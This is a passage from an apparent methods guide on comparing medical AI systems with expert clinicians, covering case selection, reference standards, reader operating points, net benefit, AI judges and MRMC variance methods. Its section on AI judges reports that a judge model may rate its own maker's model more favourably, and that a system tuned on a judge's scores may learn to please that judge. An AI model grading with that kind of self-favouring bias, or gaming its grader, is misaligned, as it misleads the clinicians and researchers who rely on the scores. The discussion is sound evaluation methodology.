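Selecting cases because one side got them wrong distorts the comparison even more. In the example above, the AI finds 15 of the 25 cancers that the radiologist missed, so a study of only those 25 would score the AI at 60% and the original radiologist at zero. A study of only the 25 that the AI missed would reverse the scores.

One of the 12 studies in Freeman and colleagues' review used only mammograms on which radiologists had missed a cancer. New readers would find some of these cancers, because a miss is partly bad luck. In Evans and colleagues' study, for example, all six readers found the same seven cancers that had earlier been missed. But the cases would still be harder than average for radiologists, and might not be for an AI that makes different mistakes.

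Medical journals create a milder version of the problem when they select cases that puzzled doctors, like the journal cases used in the MAI-DxO studies. Builders of AI benchmarks create the opposite bias if they discard every question that current models answer correctly, because the remaining questions have been selected for being hard for models but not for being hard for people.

### Exclusions, sites and subgroups

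Investigators also drop cases after sampling them. The study of an entire screening population excluded a modest 5.3% of its mammograms, but the reasons for exclusions matter more than the number. If an AI can't process 5% of scans and is right on 90% of the rest, it is right on 85.5% of all scans. Leaving out the failed scans overstates the AI's accuracy unless a hospital would send them to a radiologist. Investigators should list every exclusion with its reason, and set the exclusion rules before anyone sees the AI's or the experts' answers.

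An AI may also do worse on images from hospitals or machines unlike those in its training data. In four of the five stand-alone studies that Freeman and colleagues describe in detail, nearly all the images came from one manufacturer's machines. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a pooled AUC of 0.928 for four European studies and 0.840 for six from outside Europe and North America. Those studies used different software on different populations, so geography may not be the cause. Radiologists did better than the AI in one program, with an AUC of 0.93 against 0.83, but the AI did better in a Korean program, with 0.80 against 0.74. A claim that covers many hospitals needs cases from several of them, preferably including some that supplied no training data.

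An AI system and human experts can tie overall even when one side does much worse in a subgroup. Dense breast tissue can hide tumors on a mammogram, yet only seven of the 26 studies in the same review reported results by breast density. Investigators have to plan for subgroups when they choose the cases. If only ten of 100 cancers are in dense breasts, a sensitivity of 80% in that group has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so the study could detect only a very large difference.

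### McKinney and colleagues' two mammogram sets

*International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues, 2020) compared a Google system with the decisions radiologists had made when they first saw the mammograms. Since these were real clinical decisions, the radiologists had worked at the normal prevalence of cancer.

The British set was a random 10% sample of women screened at two London sites. It contained 25,856 women, of whom 414 (1.6%) had a cancer diagnosis within three years. The American set came from one academic medical center and was enriched with cancer cases. It included all 1,511 women who had a biopsy during the study period and a random subset of those who never did, 3,097 women in all. Of these, 686 (22%) had a cancer diagnosis within about two years.

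Including every biopsied woman adds cases that radiologists got wrong. In the American set, 825 women, about a third of those without cancer, had a biopsy but no cancer diagnosis within that period. Radiologists had presumably recalled many of them, so a simple count would greatly understate the radiologists' specificity. McKinney and colleagues corrected for this with inverse probability weighting, which counts each woman in proportion to the number of similar women she represents. The investigators sampled only a small fraction of the women without a biopsy, so each one in the sample counts many times.

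The AI reduced false positives by 5.7 percentage points in the American set and 1.2 in the British set, and missed cancers by 9.4 and 2.7 points. The British results needed no correction for enrichment and are the better guide to ordinary screening. The AI's smaller lead there doesn't show that the weighting failed, because the two countries also differ in how often they screen women and how they read mammograms. Verification bias would have favored the radiologists in both sets, so it can't explain the AI's better results.

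A version of the AI trained only on British data still beat the radiologists on the American set. This suggests that its performance can carry over between countries, although the American images came from a single center.

### Eight diagnoses in the emergency department

A current example outside imaging is the MIRA study, *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, which used 574 emergency department records from MIMIC-IV, a public database from one American academic hospital. Each patient had one of eight conditions, including appendicitis, pneumonia and pancreatic cancer. A program selected patients with the relevant diagnosis codes. Physicians then reviewed a sample of 600 records and dropped 26 with incomplete data, including some from pneumonia patients whose X-rays came from elsewhere.

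The ten physicians worked on 311 of the records, with 21 to 45 patients per condition, and each record went to one physician from each of two groups. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports that MIRA was right on 87.8% of the 311, a group of four experienced specialists on 78.1%, and a mixed group of residents (doctors in specialist training) and specialists on 71.1%. The often-quoted 78% is therefore the score of the four specialists, not of all ten physicians. MIRA scored 88.9% on the full 574, so the smaller set was about as hard for it as the whole.

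The larger problem is how the 574 patients were selected. To make sure that the evidence for each diagnosis was available early, the researchers selected patients using both the first emergency diagnosis and the final one, and left out people whom doctors had admitted with a completely different condition in mind. So in nearly every case, the emergency doctors who treated these patients had suspected the right condition, or something close to it, from the start. The specialists in the study, who questioned a simulated patient and could not examine anyone, were right in only 78% of cases. The sample supports the claim that MIRA beat specialists in the simulation, but it can't show whether MIRA would beat emergency doctors at work, because it leaves out the patients those doctors misjudged, whom a better diagnostician could help most.

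Reviewers for *Nature* raised related objections. All the patients needed admission, and the selection removed ambiguous cases, which are common in emergency medicine. The simulated patients drew their answers from discharge summaries, which are tidier than what a frightened person says on arrival. The researchers replied that the database has too little information on patients who went home, and that testing anyone on records without the essential evidence would make no sense. Both points are fair, but the sample still lacks ambiguous cases and patients who went home.

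The researchers added 80 constructed cases, 40 of pneumonia and 40 of pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), some severe enough for admission and some not. MIRA did not send home any patient who needed admission. This is encouraging, but an agent that admitted everyone would get the same result, so the number of unnecessary admissions matters too.

### Repairing a flawed sample

Investigators can fix some flaws without starting again. If they know how the mix of cases differs from the target population, they can reweight the results. In the spectrum example, they would take each side's sensitivity for large and small tumors and combine them in the proportions found in screening, 40% large and 60% small. This changes a four-point lead for the radiologists into a three-point lead for the AI.

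Reweighting makes the result less precise, because the cases that are rare in the sample get most of the weight. If the study had 80 large tumors and 20 small ones, the standard error of the AI's reweighted sensitivity would be about 6 percentage points, against about 4 for 100 tumors in the natural proportions. Reweighting also can't represent patients whom the sample left out. Weights could adjust MIRA's eight conditions to their usual frequencies, but they couldn't account for the many emergency patients who have none of them. Nor can reweighting undo the prevalence effect, because the readers made their decisions while seeing an unnatural number of diseased cases.

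Reporting results by stratum (for each tumor size, diagnosis or hospital) is useful even when nobody knows the right weights for combining them. A hospital that sees many small tumors can then weight the results to match its own patients. Investigators should publish the number of cases in each stratum and a confidence interval for each result, since some strata will have very few cases.

The strongest fix is to add a second set of ordinary cases, taken consecutively from the setting the claim is about. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists a 2026 study in *Science* that used both kinds. On prepared written cases, OpenAI's o1 model scored 89% on treatment decisions, against 34% for physicians, and 97% on diagnostic reasoning, against 74%. On 76 real emergency department cases, it gave the exact or nearly exact diagnosis at triage in 67.1%, against 55.3% for physicians, a smaller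 lead of 12 points, or nine patients. The tasks and scoring also differed, so the case mix may not be the only reason the lead shrank, but a study with only the prepared cases would have suggested a much larger advantage.

The ordinary set can be small if it is meant to check whether the AI still outperforms the experts, and it can use the experts' existing decisions if new readings are too expensive. If normal prevalence matters, investigators can insert test cases into the experts' daily work, as Evans and colleagues did, with the hospital's approval and a safeguard against anyone acting on a fictitious patient's report.

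## Setting the right answer and scoring both sides

After choosing the cases, investigators must decide the right answer to each one and how to score both sides against it. Either decision can give one side a lead unrelated to skill.

### Biopsy, follow-up, panel or vote

| Reference standard | How it settles a case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | A pathologist examines tissue | Only patients whom someone suspected have one |
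| Follow-up | The patient turns out to be well or ill some years later | It is slow, and a disease that began after the scan looks like a miss |
| Expert panel | Experts discuss the case, often with later test results, and agree on an answer | A few members can sway the rest |
| Majority vote | Several experts judge alone and the commonest answer stands | A mistake that most experts make becomes the right answer |

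Many studies combine ways of setting the right answer. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) used pathology to confirm cancers and a normal follow-up at three years to confirm that a woman was healthy.

Investigators who use votes have to decide what to do when the experts split. Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues (2025), in *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing*, studied this with recordings of newborns' brain waves, on which experts mark seizures by eye. In one set of 79 newborns, all three experts marked 9.8% of the recording time as seizure, and they split over another 8.6%. Keeping only unanimous judgments would discard nearly half of the time that anyone had marked. The remaining cases would be the easy ones, so the AI and the experts would both score too well, and the scores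 could hide a real difference between them on hard cases. A majority vote keeps everything but treats a 2–1 split as being as certain as a unanimous verdict.

### When the reference standard shares someone's mistakes

A panel of radiologists that sets the right answers from the same images the study's readers see will tend to make the same mistakes as those readers. Suppose the panel is wrong on 10 of 100 yes-or-no cases. The AI is right on 84 of the other 90 and on 8 of these 10, so its true accuracy is 92%. The readers are right on 83 of the 90 but on only 2 of the 10, so their true accuracy is 85%. Scored against the panel, the AI gets 86% and the readers get 91%, because the readers get credit for 8 mistakes they share with the panel and the AI loses credit for 8 correct answers.

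The distortion is worse if the readers supply the votes. Imagine three readers and an AI, each correct 80% of the time and making mistakes independently. Each reader agrees with the majority vote 84% of the time, partly because the reader's own vote helps decide it. The AI, which has no vote, agrees only 74% of the time. If investigators must use the readers' opinions, they can score each reader against the other readers' votes and score the AI against those same votes.

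The AI has the advantage when its developers trained it on labels from the same kind of panel that sets the right answers. Hekler, Kather and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification*, using photographs of melanomas and harmless moles. Every lesion had both a biopsy result and a majority vote from dermatologists, and the researchers trained the same type of network on one or the other.

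| | Accuracy against the dermatologists' vote | Accuracy against biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| AI trained on the votes | 75.0% | 64.2% |
| AI trained on biopsies | 64.5% | 73.8% |

The dermatologists' vote matched the biopsy on 65% of the test images, and the AI trained on their votes did about as well, having learned their mistakes along with their skill. Using dermatologists' votes as the reference standard would have overstated this AI's accuracy by about 11 points and ranked it above the more accurate AI. The networks are old, and the lesions were unusually difficult because doctors had thought all of them worth a biopsy, but any model trained on expert opinion could have the same problem.

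A different reference standard can also change a study's conclusion. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 high-school students looked for arthritis on 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from a deliberately imperfect AI. Measured against the labels in the public collection that supplied the X-rays, their accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the AI's help (P = 0.002). A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then regraded the X-rays and judged 23 of them borderline. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance. A gain is harder to detect with fewer images, but it was also not significant on all 50, whether the researchers counted the borderline ones as healthy or as diseased. The AI had learned from labels in the same collection, so some of the original gain may have come from students copying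 errors it had picked up from those labels.

It isn't clear that the new panel was closer to the truth. Before its members discussed the images, they agreed with a kappa of only 0.18 on the five-grade scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Students' results are also a poor guide to how experts would perform.

A panel makes a better reference standard if it has information the readers lack, such as later scans or test results, and if none of its members are in the study. Panel members should record their opinions separately before they discuss a case, and they shouldn't see either side's answers. Investigators can then publish the votes and check whether the result holds on the cases the panel found easy.

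### Why averaging makes experts look worse

An AI system usually gives each case a score, so researchers can try every threshold and draw its whole ROC curve. An expert who answers yes or no has a single operating point. Researchers often average the experts' sensitivities and specificities separately and check whether the resulting point falls below the AI's curve. *Docs are ROCs* (Oakden-Rayner and Palmer, 2020) cites a review in which at least 70% of publications comparing people with AI reported averages of this kind or figures derived from them.

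These averages are biased against the experts. Suppose the AI and two readers all have the same ability, the one in the bell-curve model from the discussion of clinical history, where the average diseased case looks two standard deviations worse than the average healthy one. One reader is reluctant to call a case diseased, and the other is not.

| | False alarms | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious reader | 2% | 48% |
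| Less cautious reader | 30% | 93% |
| Average of the two readers | 16% | 70% |
| AI, with its threshold set to give 16% false alarms | 16% | 84% |

Both readers lie on the AI's curve, yet their average is 14 points below it. The curve bows upward, so the midpoint between any two points on it lies below the curve. The error depends on how much the readers' thresholds differ. With readers at 5% and 15% false alarms, it would be only about three points.

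Whether this is a mistake depends on the claim. If a hospital sends half its patients to each of these readers, it will catch 70% of disease with 16% false alarms, and an AI with a fixed threshold would catch 84% with the same number of false alarms. That is a fair argument for replacing the readers with the AI. But it does not show that the AI is better at telling sick patients from healthy ones, and the hospital might get the same improvement by getting its two readers to use the same threshold.

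### Ratings, summary curves and matched thresholds

One remedy is to collect confidence ratings from each expert, so that everyone has a curve. The ratings need several levels, because joining too few points with straight lines underestimates the AUC. In the same model, a reader with a true AUC of 0.92 gets only 0.83 this way from yes-or-no answers with 10% false alarms. With five rating levels spread sensibly over the range, the AUC is about 0.91. The underestimate is very small for an AI that scores cases from 0 to 100.

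Oakden-Rayner and Palmer object that ratings can be artificial. A radiologist reports that a lung nodule is present or absent, and has no practice at giving it a score out of 100. They propose using a summary ROC curve, which statisticians developed to combine studies of a diagnostic test. This method treats each reader as a separate study and fits one curve through all the operating points. It requires only each reader's counts of correct and incorrect answers.

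They applied the summary curve to several well-known comparisons. Esteva and colleagues had compared a skin cancer classifier with 22 dermatologists, and the dermatologists' average point fell inside the AI's curve. Only four of the 22 did worse than that average point. The summary curve gave the dermatologists an AUC of 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 0.98), against 0.94 for the AI. For CheXNet, an AI that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, the original researchers had reported a significant win over four radiologists. The AI's AUC was 0.77, and the summary curve gave the radiologists 0.73, with an interval from 0.66 to 0.83 that includes the AI's figure.

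These reanalyses are rough, because Oakden-Rayner and Palmer read most of the operating points off published graphs. A summary curve is also guesswork in regions where no reader has a threshold, so its total area is less trustworthy than its height near the readers' points. Analyzing one expert at a time also avoids averaging. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) does this with one radiologist's ratings, but the result applies only to that radiologist.

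The simplest remedy is to match the AI's threshold to each reader separately. Investigators set the AI to the cautious reader's 2% false alarm rate and compare sensitivities, do the same at the other reader's 30%, and average the two differences. In the example, both differences are zero, so the readers correctly come out equal to the AI. Matching the AI to the readers' average operating point would keep the averaging error.

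A reader's operating point also depends on the instructions. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, readers worked either with no limit on recalls or with a limit of 10%. With the limit, median sensitivity fell from 0.80 to 0.55 and specificity rose from 0.81 to 0.95. On the bell-curve model, the two points imply almost the same ability, with separations of 1.7 and 1.8. But the readers' AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.75, so the limit seems to have affected how they used the rating scale too. Investigators should tell readers how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss, and use the same weighting to choose the AI's threshold.

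### Chen and colleagues' 552 readers

An early comparison with an unusually large group of readers shows how much the threshold matters. British mammogram readers regularly take a quality test called PERFORMS, given in sets of 60 difficult screening cases. Chen, Taib and Darker (2023), in *Performance of a Breast Cancer Detection AI Algorithm*, ran a commercial AI system on two of these sets and compared it with 552 people who had already read them. According to *AI Performs Comparably to Human Readers of Mammograms* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher, RSNA, the readers were 315 radiologists, 206 radiographers and 31 breast clinicians, and made up 68% of the national screening program's readers.

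| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Average reader | 90% | 76% |
| AI at the developer's threshold | 84% | 89% |
| AI at thresholds matched to the average reader | 91% | 77% |

The last row combines results from two slightly different thresholds. The 91% comes from matching the readers' specificity, and the 77% from matching their sensitivity. At the developer's threshold, the AI seems to miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms than the readers, but at the matched thresholds the two perform almost identically.

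Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not demonstrate equivalence, although the press release described the results as strong evidence that AI can perform as well as human readers. The 120 cases included only 70 breasts with cancer, so the AI's sensitivity of 84% was uncertain by about nine points either way. Matching to the average reader also made the AI look slightly better. However, the AI had a higher AUC than the readers (0.93 versus 0.88), but the difference was not significant.

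The follow-up by Taib and colleagues used ten PERFORMS sets, with 600 cases and 1,258 readers, and this time the AI outperformed the readers, with an AUC of 0.942 against 0.878. At matched sensitivity, its specificity was 87.9%, against 79.2% for the average reader. The AI's developer paid for the study but had no part in producing it. The readers rated breasts from 1 to 5 and the AI scored them from 0 to 100, so coarse ratings and averaging may account for some of the AI's lead, though probably not all.

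The AI matched the readers' sensitivity at a threshold of about 3 in the first study and 10.5 in the second. The researchers could find these thresholds only by looking at the results, so a clinic could not have used them. Matching sensitivity is a way to compare skill, but a study should also report how the AI did at the threshold its users would use.

Taib and colleagues also checked whether the AI and the readers had marked the cancer in the right place. An AI can be right to recall a woman and still direct the surgeon to healthy tissue. Under this stricter rule, the AI's AUC fell to 0.929 and the readers' to 0.851. Scoring only the final yes or no would have missed mistakes on both sides, and more of the readers' than the AI's.

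### Putting a price on errors

If one side finds more disease and the other raises fewer false alarms, someone has to decide how many false alarms one missed case is worth. Net benefit includes that decision in the score. It counts the diseased people a side finds, subtracts the false alarms multiplied by a weight, and divides by the number of people tested. The weight is *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the lowest chance of disease at which more tests are worthwhile. If doctors would recall a woman for more tests once her chance of cancer reaches 2%, the weight is 2/98, so 49 false alarms cancel out one cancer found.

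Suppose the first two rows of the table above applied to 10,000 women, 70 of them with cancer. The AI would find 59 cancers and raise about 1,090 false alarms. The readers would find 63 and raise about 2,380. With the 2% rule, the AI scores 59 − 1,090/49, or about 37 per 10,000 women, and the readers score 63 − 2,380/49, or about 14. The readers would score higher only if the program would accept more than about 300 false alarms to find one more cancer. Readers in real screening recall far fewer women than the 24% in this test, so the example illustrates the method but can't tell a program which side to choose.

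Unlike AUC, net benefit depends on prevalence and on a value judgment. Investigators can avoid imposing their own values by plotting net benefit over a range of exchange rates, so that each hospital can find the result at its own rate.

### Grading written answers

Language models and physicians can word a correct diagnosis or treatment plan in many ways, so investigators need graders and usually a rubric, which is a written set of criteria for awarding points. In the MAI-DxO study, Nori and colleagues scored diagnoses from 1 to 5 and counted a diagnosis as correct if it scored at least 4, meaning that the core disease was right and any missing detail would leave the treatment largely unchanged. A diagnosis in the right general category with a major error about the cause scored 3 and counted as wrong.

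Graders should not know which answers came from the AI, because they may expect one side to be better. Even with the names removed, a grader who has read a dozen answers from each side can probably guess the author. Language models tend to write long, tidy answers with headings, while a busy doctor may write two lines with abbreviations. Investigators can ask the graders to guess who wrote each answer, then publish how often they were right. They can also set a word limit, or have an assistant put all the answers into one format, as long as someone checks that the rewriting didn't add or remove anything.

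Physicians also often disagree when they apply rubrics. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians judged whether an AI's answer to a health question met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation, so replacing the harsh graders would barely help. The odds of disagreement were more than twice as high when the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Clearer questions should therefore improve agreement, but only a little, because this factor explained only about 3% of the variation.

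Readers often cannot check what instructions graders received. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined papers from language technology conferences in which people had judged long texts written by AI. Only about half of the papers included the guidelines given to the graders.

### AI judges

Physicians are expensive, so researchers increasingly use a language model to grade answers. Nori and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 as the judge, the same model behind MAI-DxO's best results. To check its grading, they had Microsoft's own physicians grade 56 of MAI-DxO's diagnoses and 56 of the human participants'. The judge and the physicians disagreed on only five diagnoses, and in four of those the physicians thought the judge had been too strict. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.70 for the AI's diagnoses and 0.87 for the humans'. Errors like these could not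 produce a 60-point gap between the two sides. Nori and colleagues were right to check each side separately, because a judge that is too strict with only one side distorts the comparison much more than one that is equally strict with both.

Other tests of AI judges have been less reassuring. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared AI judges' agreement with physicians to the physicians' agreement with one another on five tasks. The best judge on each task sometimes did better than the physicians. On emergency cases, Anthropic's Claude agreed with physicians on 91% of scores, while physicians agreed with one another on 88%. But no unmodified model matched the physicians on all five tasks. On one set of diagnostic cases, physicians and Google's Gemini both scored the answers at 74% on average, but OpenAI's GPT-5 scored the same answers at 59%. Changing the judge can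 therefore shift a score by more than many AI systems' lead over experts.

An AI judge may also favor models from its own maker. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ranked second of four models for safety when it graded itself, but near the bottom when other companies' models graded it. The AI judges were also more lenient than clinicians. Even when all the AI judges agreed, the stricter clinician disagreed with them on about one item in four.

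An AI judge can agree with clinicians on most cases and still miss the unsafe ones. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example with 100 notes, five of them unsafe. A judge that passes all five and wrongly fails five safe ones still agrees with clinicians on 90 notes, but its kappa is slightly below zero, so it does no better than chance. In one real evaluation the paper describes, AI judges passed between 89% and 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

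Investigators should fix the AI judge's model and instructions before the test, choose a judge from a different company than the AI under test, and have several physicians grade a random sample of both sides' answers without seeing the judge's scores. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that, in one review, 13 of 49 healthcare studies with AI judges had no check by human experts. Developers shouldn't tune their system on the judge's scores and then use the same judge for the final result, since the system may only have learned to produce answers that judge scores highly.

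### When there is no firm right answer

No later test can settle whether a newborn's brain waves showed a seizure at a given moment, so expert opinion is the best available evidence. Investigators can test whether the AI could replace one of the experts without noticeably changing how well the group agrees, instead of scoring it against a vote. This is called the multi-rater statistical Turing test, after Alan Turing's idea of testing whether a machine can pass for a person.

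Suppose any two of three experts agree on 90% of moments, and the AI agrees with each expert on 84%. If the AI replaces one expert, the group has one human pair at 90% and two mixed pairs at 84%, so average agreement falls to 86%. In the version Kljajic and colleagues recommend, researchers measure agreement with kappa, replace each expert with the AI in turn and average the three changes. They then repeat the calculation on many random resamples of the data to estimate the uncertainty in the average change. The AI passes if, even at the 5th percentile of the resampled changes, agreement drops by less than a margin based on the uncertainty in the experts' own agreement.

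Some versions of this test pass almost anyone. Kljajic and colleagues simulated groups of 30 raters, some accurate and some not, and measured how well each version told them apart, using a weighted score on which passing everyone earns 0.656. The recommended version scored between 0.964 and 0.993. A version in which the AI only has to do as well as one of the experts scored between 0.658 and 0.662, barely better than passing everyone. A version in which the AI has to do as well as every expert was too strict and often rejected accurate raters.

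They also tried the tests on a real seizure detector from 2019. Its AUC of 0.908 sounds good, and an earlier study had found it non-inferior to experts by a different criterion. The detector failed the recommended test because the pessimistic estimate was a fall in kappa of 0.176, and the margin allowed a fall of only 0.077. It passed a more lenient version that compares the AI's agreement with the majority vote to the experts' agreement with one another.

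The simulated raters may not behave like real ones. The margin depends on the amount of data rather than on how much a missed seizure would harm a baby, so a small study usually has a wider margin, which could allow a weaker AI to pass. The test also can't show that an AI is better than the experts. An AI that learned the experts' shared mistakes would pass easily, and one that correctly spotted seizures they all missed could fail because it would lower the group's agreement.

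## Allowing for variation between experts and between cases

After scoring the AI system and the experts, investigators need to find out whether the gap between them would hold with other experts and cases. How well they can do this depends on how much evidence the study contains, which is usually less than one would expect from the number of answers.

### Why 20 readers and 50 cases don't give 1,000 observations

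Suppose 20 readers judge the same 50 cases, and each is right 80% of the time. If the 1,000 answers were independent, the standard error of the average accuracy would be √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.3 percentage points.

The 1,000 answers aren't independent, because some cases are hard for everyone. If all 20 readers always agreed, the study would have only 50 observations, one per case. Real readers agree less often. If any two readers' results on the same case have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the average is 6.7 times (1 + 19 × 0.3) what it would be for independent answers. The standard error is then 3.3 points, and the 1,000 answers contain about as much information as 150 independent ones.

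Treating all the answers as independent is called the pooling error. In this example, a test of whether the readers' accuracy differs from 80% would then give a significant result in about 45% of studies, instead of the intended 5%, even though their true accuracy is exactly 80%.

Answers from the same reader are also correlated, because a good reader is right more often on every kind of case. If the readers' true accuracies have a standard deviation of five percentage points, the 1,000 answers give about as much information as 130 independent ones. If the 1,000 answers came instead from four readers on 250 cases, the differences in skill would add about four times as much to the variance as the shared cases would.

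### Fixed and random readers and cases

Statisticians call readers random if the investigators treat them as a sample from a larger group to which the result should apply. They call readers fixed if the result is only about the people who took part. The same goes for cases. The choice determines what a significant win for the AI means:

| Readers | Cases | What the win supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | The AI beats the average reader of this kind on cases of this kind |
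| Fixed | Random | The AI beats the average of these particular readers on cases of this kind |
| Random | Fixed | The AI beats the average reader of this kind on these particular cases |
| Fixed | Fixed | The AI beat these readers on these cases |

Most claims about experts need the first row. The second can be enough for a hospital that wants to know whether an AI is better than its own five radiologists. The third is rarely suitable, since the cases in a study almost always represent future patients or tasks.

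One study can treat readers as fixed in one analysis and random in another. *Improved diagnostic performance of plain radiography for cervical ossification* compared an AI with radiologists at spotting a hardened ligament on neck X-rays. It treated the radiologists as fixed when comparing the AI with each of them separately, because each comparison was about one person, and as random when comparing the AI with their average.

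Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, when a result is meant to apply to readers in general. With fewer, they would treat the readers as fixed and present the result as a first step. They also complain that researchers too often fail to say which population their conclusions cover.

"Random" describes the analysis, not how investigators recruited the readers. Most studies use volunteers. The analysis accounts for chance variation in who volunteers, but if keen specialists volunteer more often than others, the result applies to keen specialists.

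### The main MRMC methods

Statisticians developed these methods for studies in which every reader judges the same patients in two ways. Examples in Gallas's FDA tutorial, *Reader Study Designs and Analysis* (2022), include comparing film with digital mammograms and microscopes with digitized slides. According to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, a typical study has 4 to 10 radiologists, 25 to 100 diseased cases and as many healthy ones.

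AUC is awkward to analyze because it describes a reader's ratings of a whole set of cases, so no single case has an AUC. According to a University of Iowa notice for a talk by Stephen Hillis, this rules out an ordinary mixed model, a type of regression that gives each reader and each patient their own random effect. A mixed model does work if the outcome is whether each answer was right. For AUC, researchers mainly use three other methods.

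The **Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz (DBM)** method, from 1992, gives each case a "pseudovalue" for each reader by recalculating the reader's AUC without that case. If a reader's AUC is 0.840 on 100 cases and 0.845 without case 17, the pseudovalue for case 17 is 100 × 0.840 − 99 × 0.845, or about 0.35. A low value means that the case pulled the AUC down. Investigators then run a standard analysis of variance on the pseudovalues, as if each reader had given each case a score. *Significance Testing using the DBM Method* describes a later correction by Hillis and colleagues, which shifts the pseudovalues so that their average exactly equals the reader's AUC.

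Critics object that pseudovalues are not separate observations, so the method lacks a firm theoretical basis. The method is still used, for example in *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (2026), which studied cardiologists working with and without AI.

The **Obuchowski-Rockette (OR)** method, from 1995, models each AUC directly as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the test (the kind of scan, for instance), an effect of the reader, an extra effect for that reader with that test, and an error. The errors are correlated because everyone judges the same cases, and the model uses three covariances to describe this. The last column gives the matching correlations from the MRI study of torn aortas described earlier.

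| Term | Which two AUCs it links | Correlation in the MRI study |
|---|---|---|
| Cov1 | Same reader, different tests | 0.43 |
| Cov2 | Different readers, same test | 0.43 |
| Cov3 | Different readers, different tests | 0.30 |

To compare two tests with J readers, investigators calculate

F = MS_T / (MS_TR + J × (Cov2 − Cov3))

MS_T is J/2 times the squared difference between the two average AUCs. MS_TR is half the sample variance of the readers' individual differences, so it is large when readers disagree about which test is better. The last term accounts for chance variation in the cases. If a set of patients is easy for everyone with both tests, the effect cancels out when the tests are compared, which is why the formula subtracts Cov3. If the patients are easy with only one test, every reader's difference shifts in the same direction, and adding readers does not reduce this error.

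Investigators also need the right degrees of freedom, which set how large F must be to count as significant. The original OR rule used J − 1 for two tests. Chakraborty, in *Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis*, a chapter of the documentation for the free software package RJafroc, describes trying it on 2,000 simulated studies in which the two tests were equally good. A valid test would have found a false difference in about 100 of them, and this one found none. In *A comparison of denominator degrees of freedom methods*, Hillis showed that the original DBM rule had a different fault. Its degrees of freedom could fall close to zero, which produced extremely wide confidence intervals. His replacement, which works for both methods, is

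(MS_TR + J × (Cov2 − Cov3))² / (MS_TR² / (J − 1))

**The U-statistic method.** This method estimates the variance of the readers' average AUC without a model of how readers or cases vary. Gallas is the main developer of both the method and iMRMC, the free software that uses it. Each pair of a diseased and a healthy case contributes a score of 1, ½ or 0 to a reader's AUC. Any two scores can share or not share a reader, a diseased case and a healthy case, which makes eight combinations. For each combination, the software averages the products of the two scores. It adds up these averages, weighted by how often each combination occurs in the study, then subtracts the average for scores that share no reader and no case, which estimates the square of the true average AUC.

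The three methods are closely related, and for most studies, using any of them matters far more than which one. If all readers judge all cases with both tests, DBM and OR give the same result as long as investigators calculate the AUCs in the same way and estimate OR's covariances by leaving out one case at a time. *Relationship between Obuchowski-Rockette-Hillis and Gallas methods* (Hillis, 2023) showed that a version of OR also produces the same variance as the U-statistic method. The two still differ in their degrees of freedom and in how they handle negative variance estimates, which can occur in small studies. OR works with almost any score, while the U-statistic method needs a score whose variance has an unbiased estimate.

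### Testing one AI against several readers

The usual layout has each reader look at a case in two ways, and an AI system doesn't fit it because it is a single judge. In *Standalone CAD*, another chapter of the RJafroc documentation, Chakraborty solves this by subtracting the AI's score from each reader's.

Let D_j be reader j's AUC minus the AI's on the same cases, and let J be the number of readers. Suppose each D_j has variance V, and any two of them have covariance Cov2 because they come from the same cases. The variance of their average is then

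(V + (J − 1) × Cov2) / J

The sample variance of the D_j, called MS_R, is easy to calculate but is smaller than V on average. If the cases happen to suit the AI, every D_j falls by a similar amount, and the spread between them doesn't change. MS_R therefore estimates V − Cov2. Putting MS_R + Cov2 in place of V gives

variance of the average difference = (MS_R + J × Cov2) / J

The average difference divided by the square root of this variance is a t statistic. Its degrees of freedom are

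(MS_R + J × Cov2)² / (MS_R² / (J − 1))

Chakraborty, following Hillis, gives these formulas for the average AUC of a single group of readers. Here, differences replace the AUCs.

Suppose four readers have AUCs of 0.80, 0.84, 0.84 and 0.88, and the AI has 0.90. The differences (reader minus AI) are −0.10, −0.06, −0.06 and −0.02, and average −0.06. Their sample variance, MS_R, is (0.04² + 0 + 0 + 0.04²) / 3, or 0.00107. Let Cov2 be 0.001.

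| | Allowing for case variation | Ignoring case variation |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the average difference | (0.00107 + 4 × 0.001) / 4 = 0.00127 | 0.00107 / 4 = 0.00027 |
| Standard error | 0.036 | 0.016 |
| t | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Degrees of freedom | 68 | 3 |
| P value | 0.10 | 0.035 |
| 95% confidence interval for the AI's lead | −0.01 to 0.13 | 0.01 to 0.11 |

The AI beat all four readers, and the lead is significant in a t-test on the four differences. That test shows only that the AI would probably beat other readers on these same cases. Once we account for which cases happened to be sampled, the lead could be due to chance.

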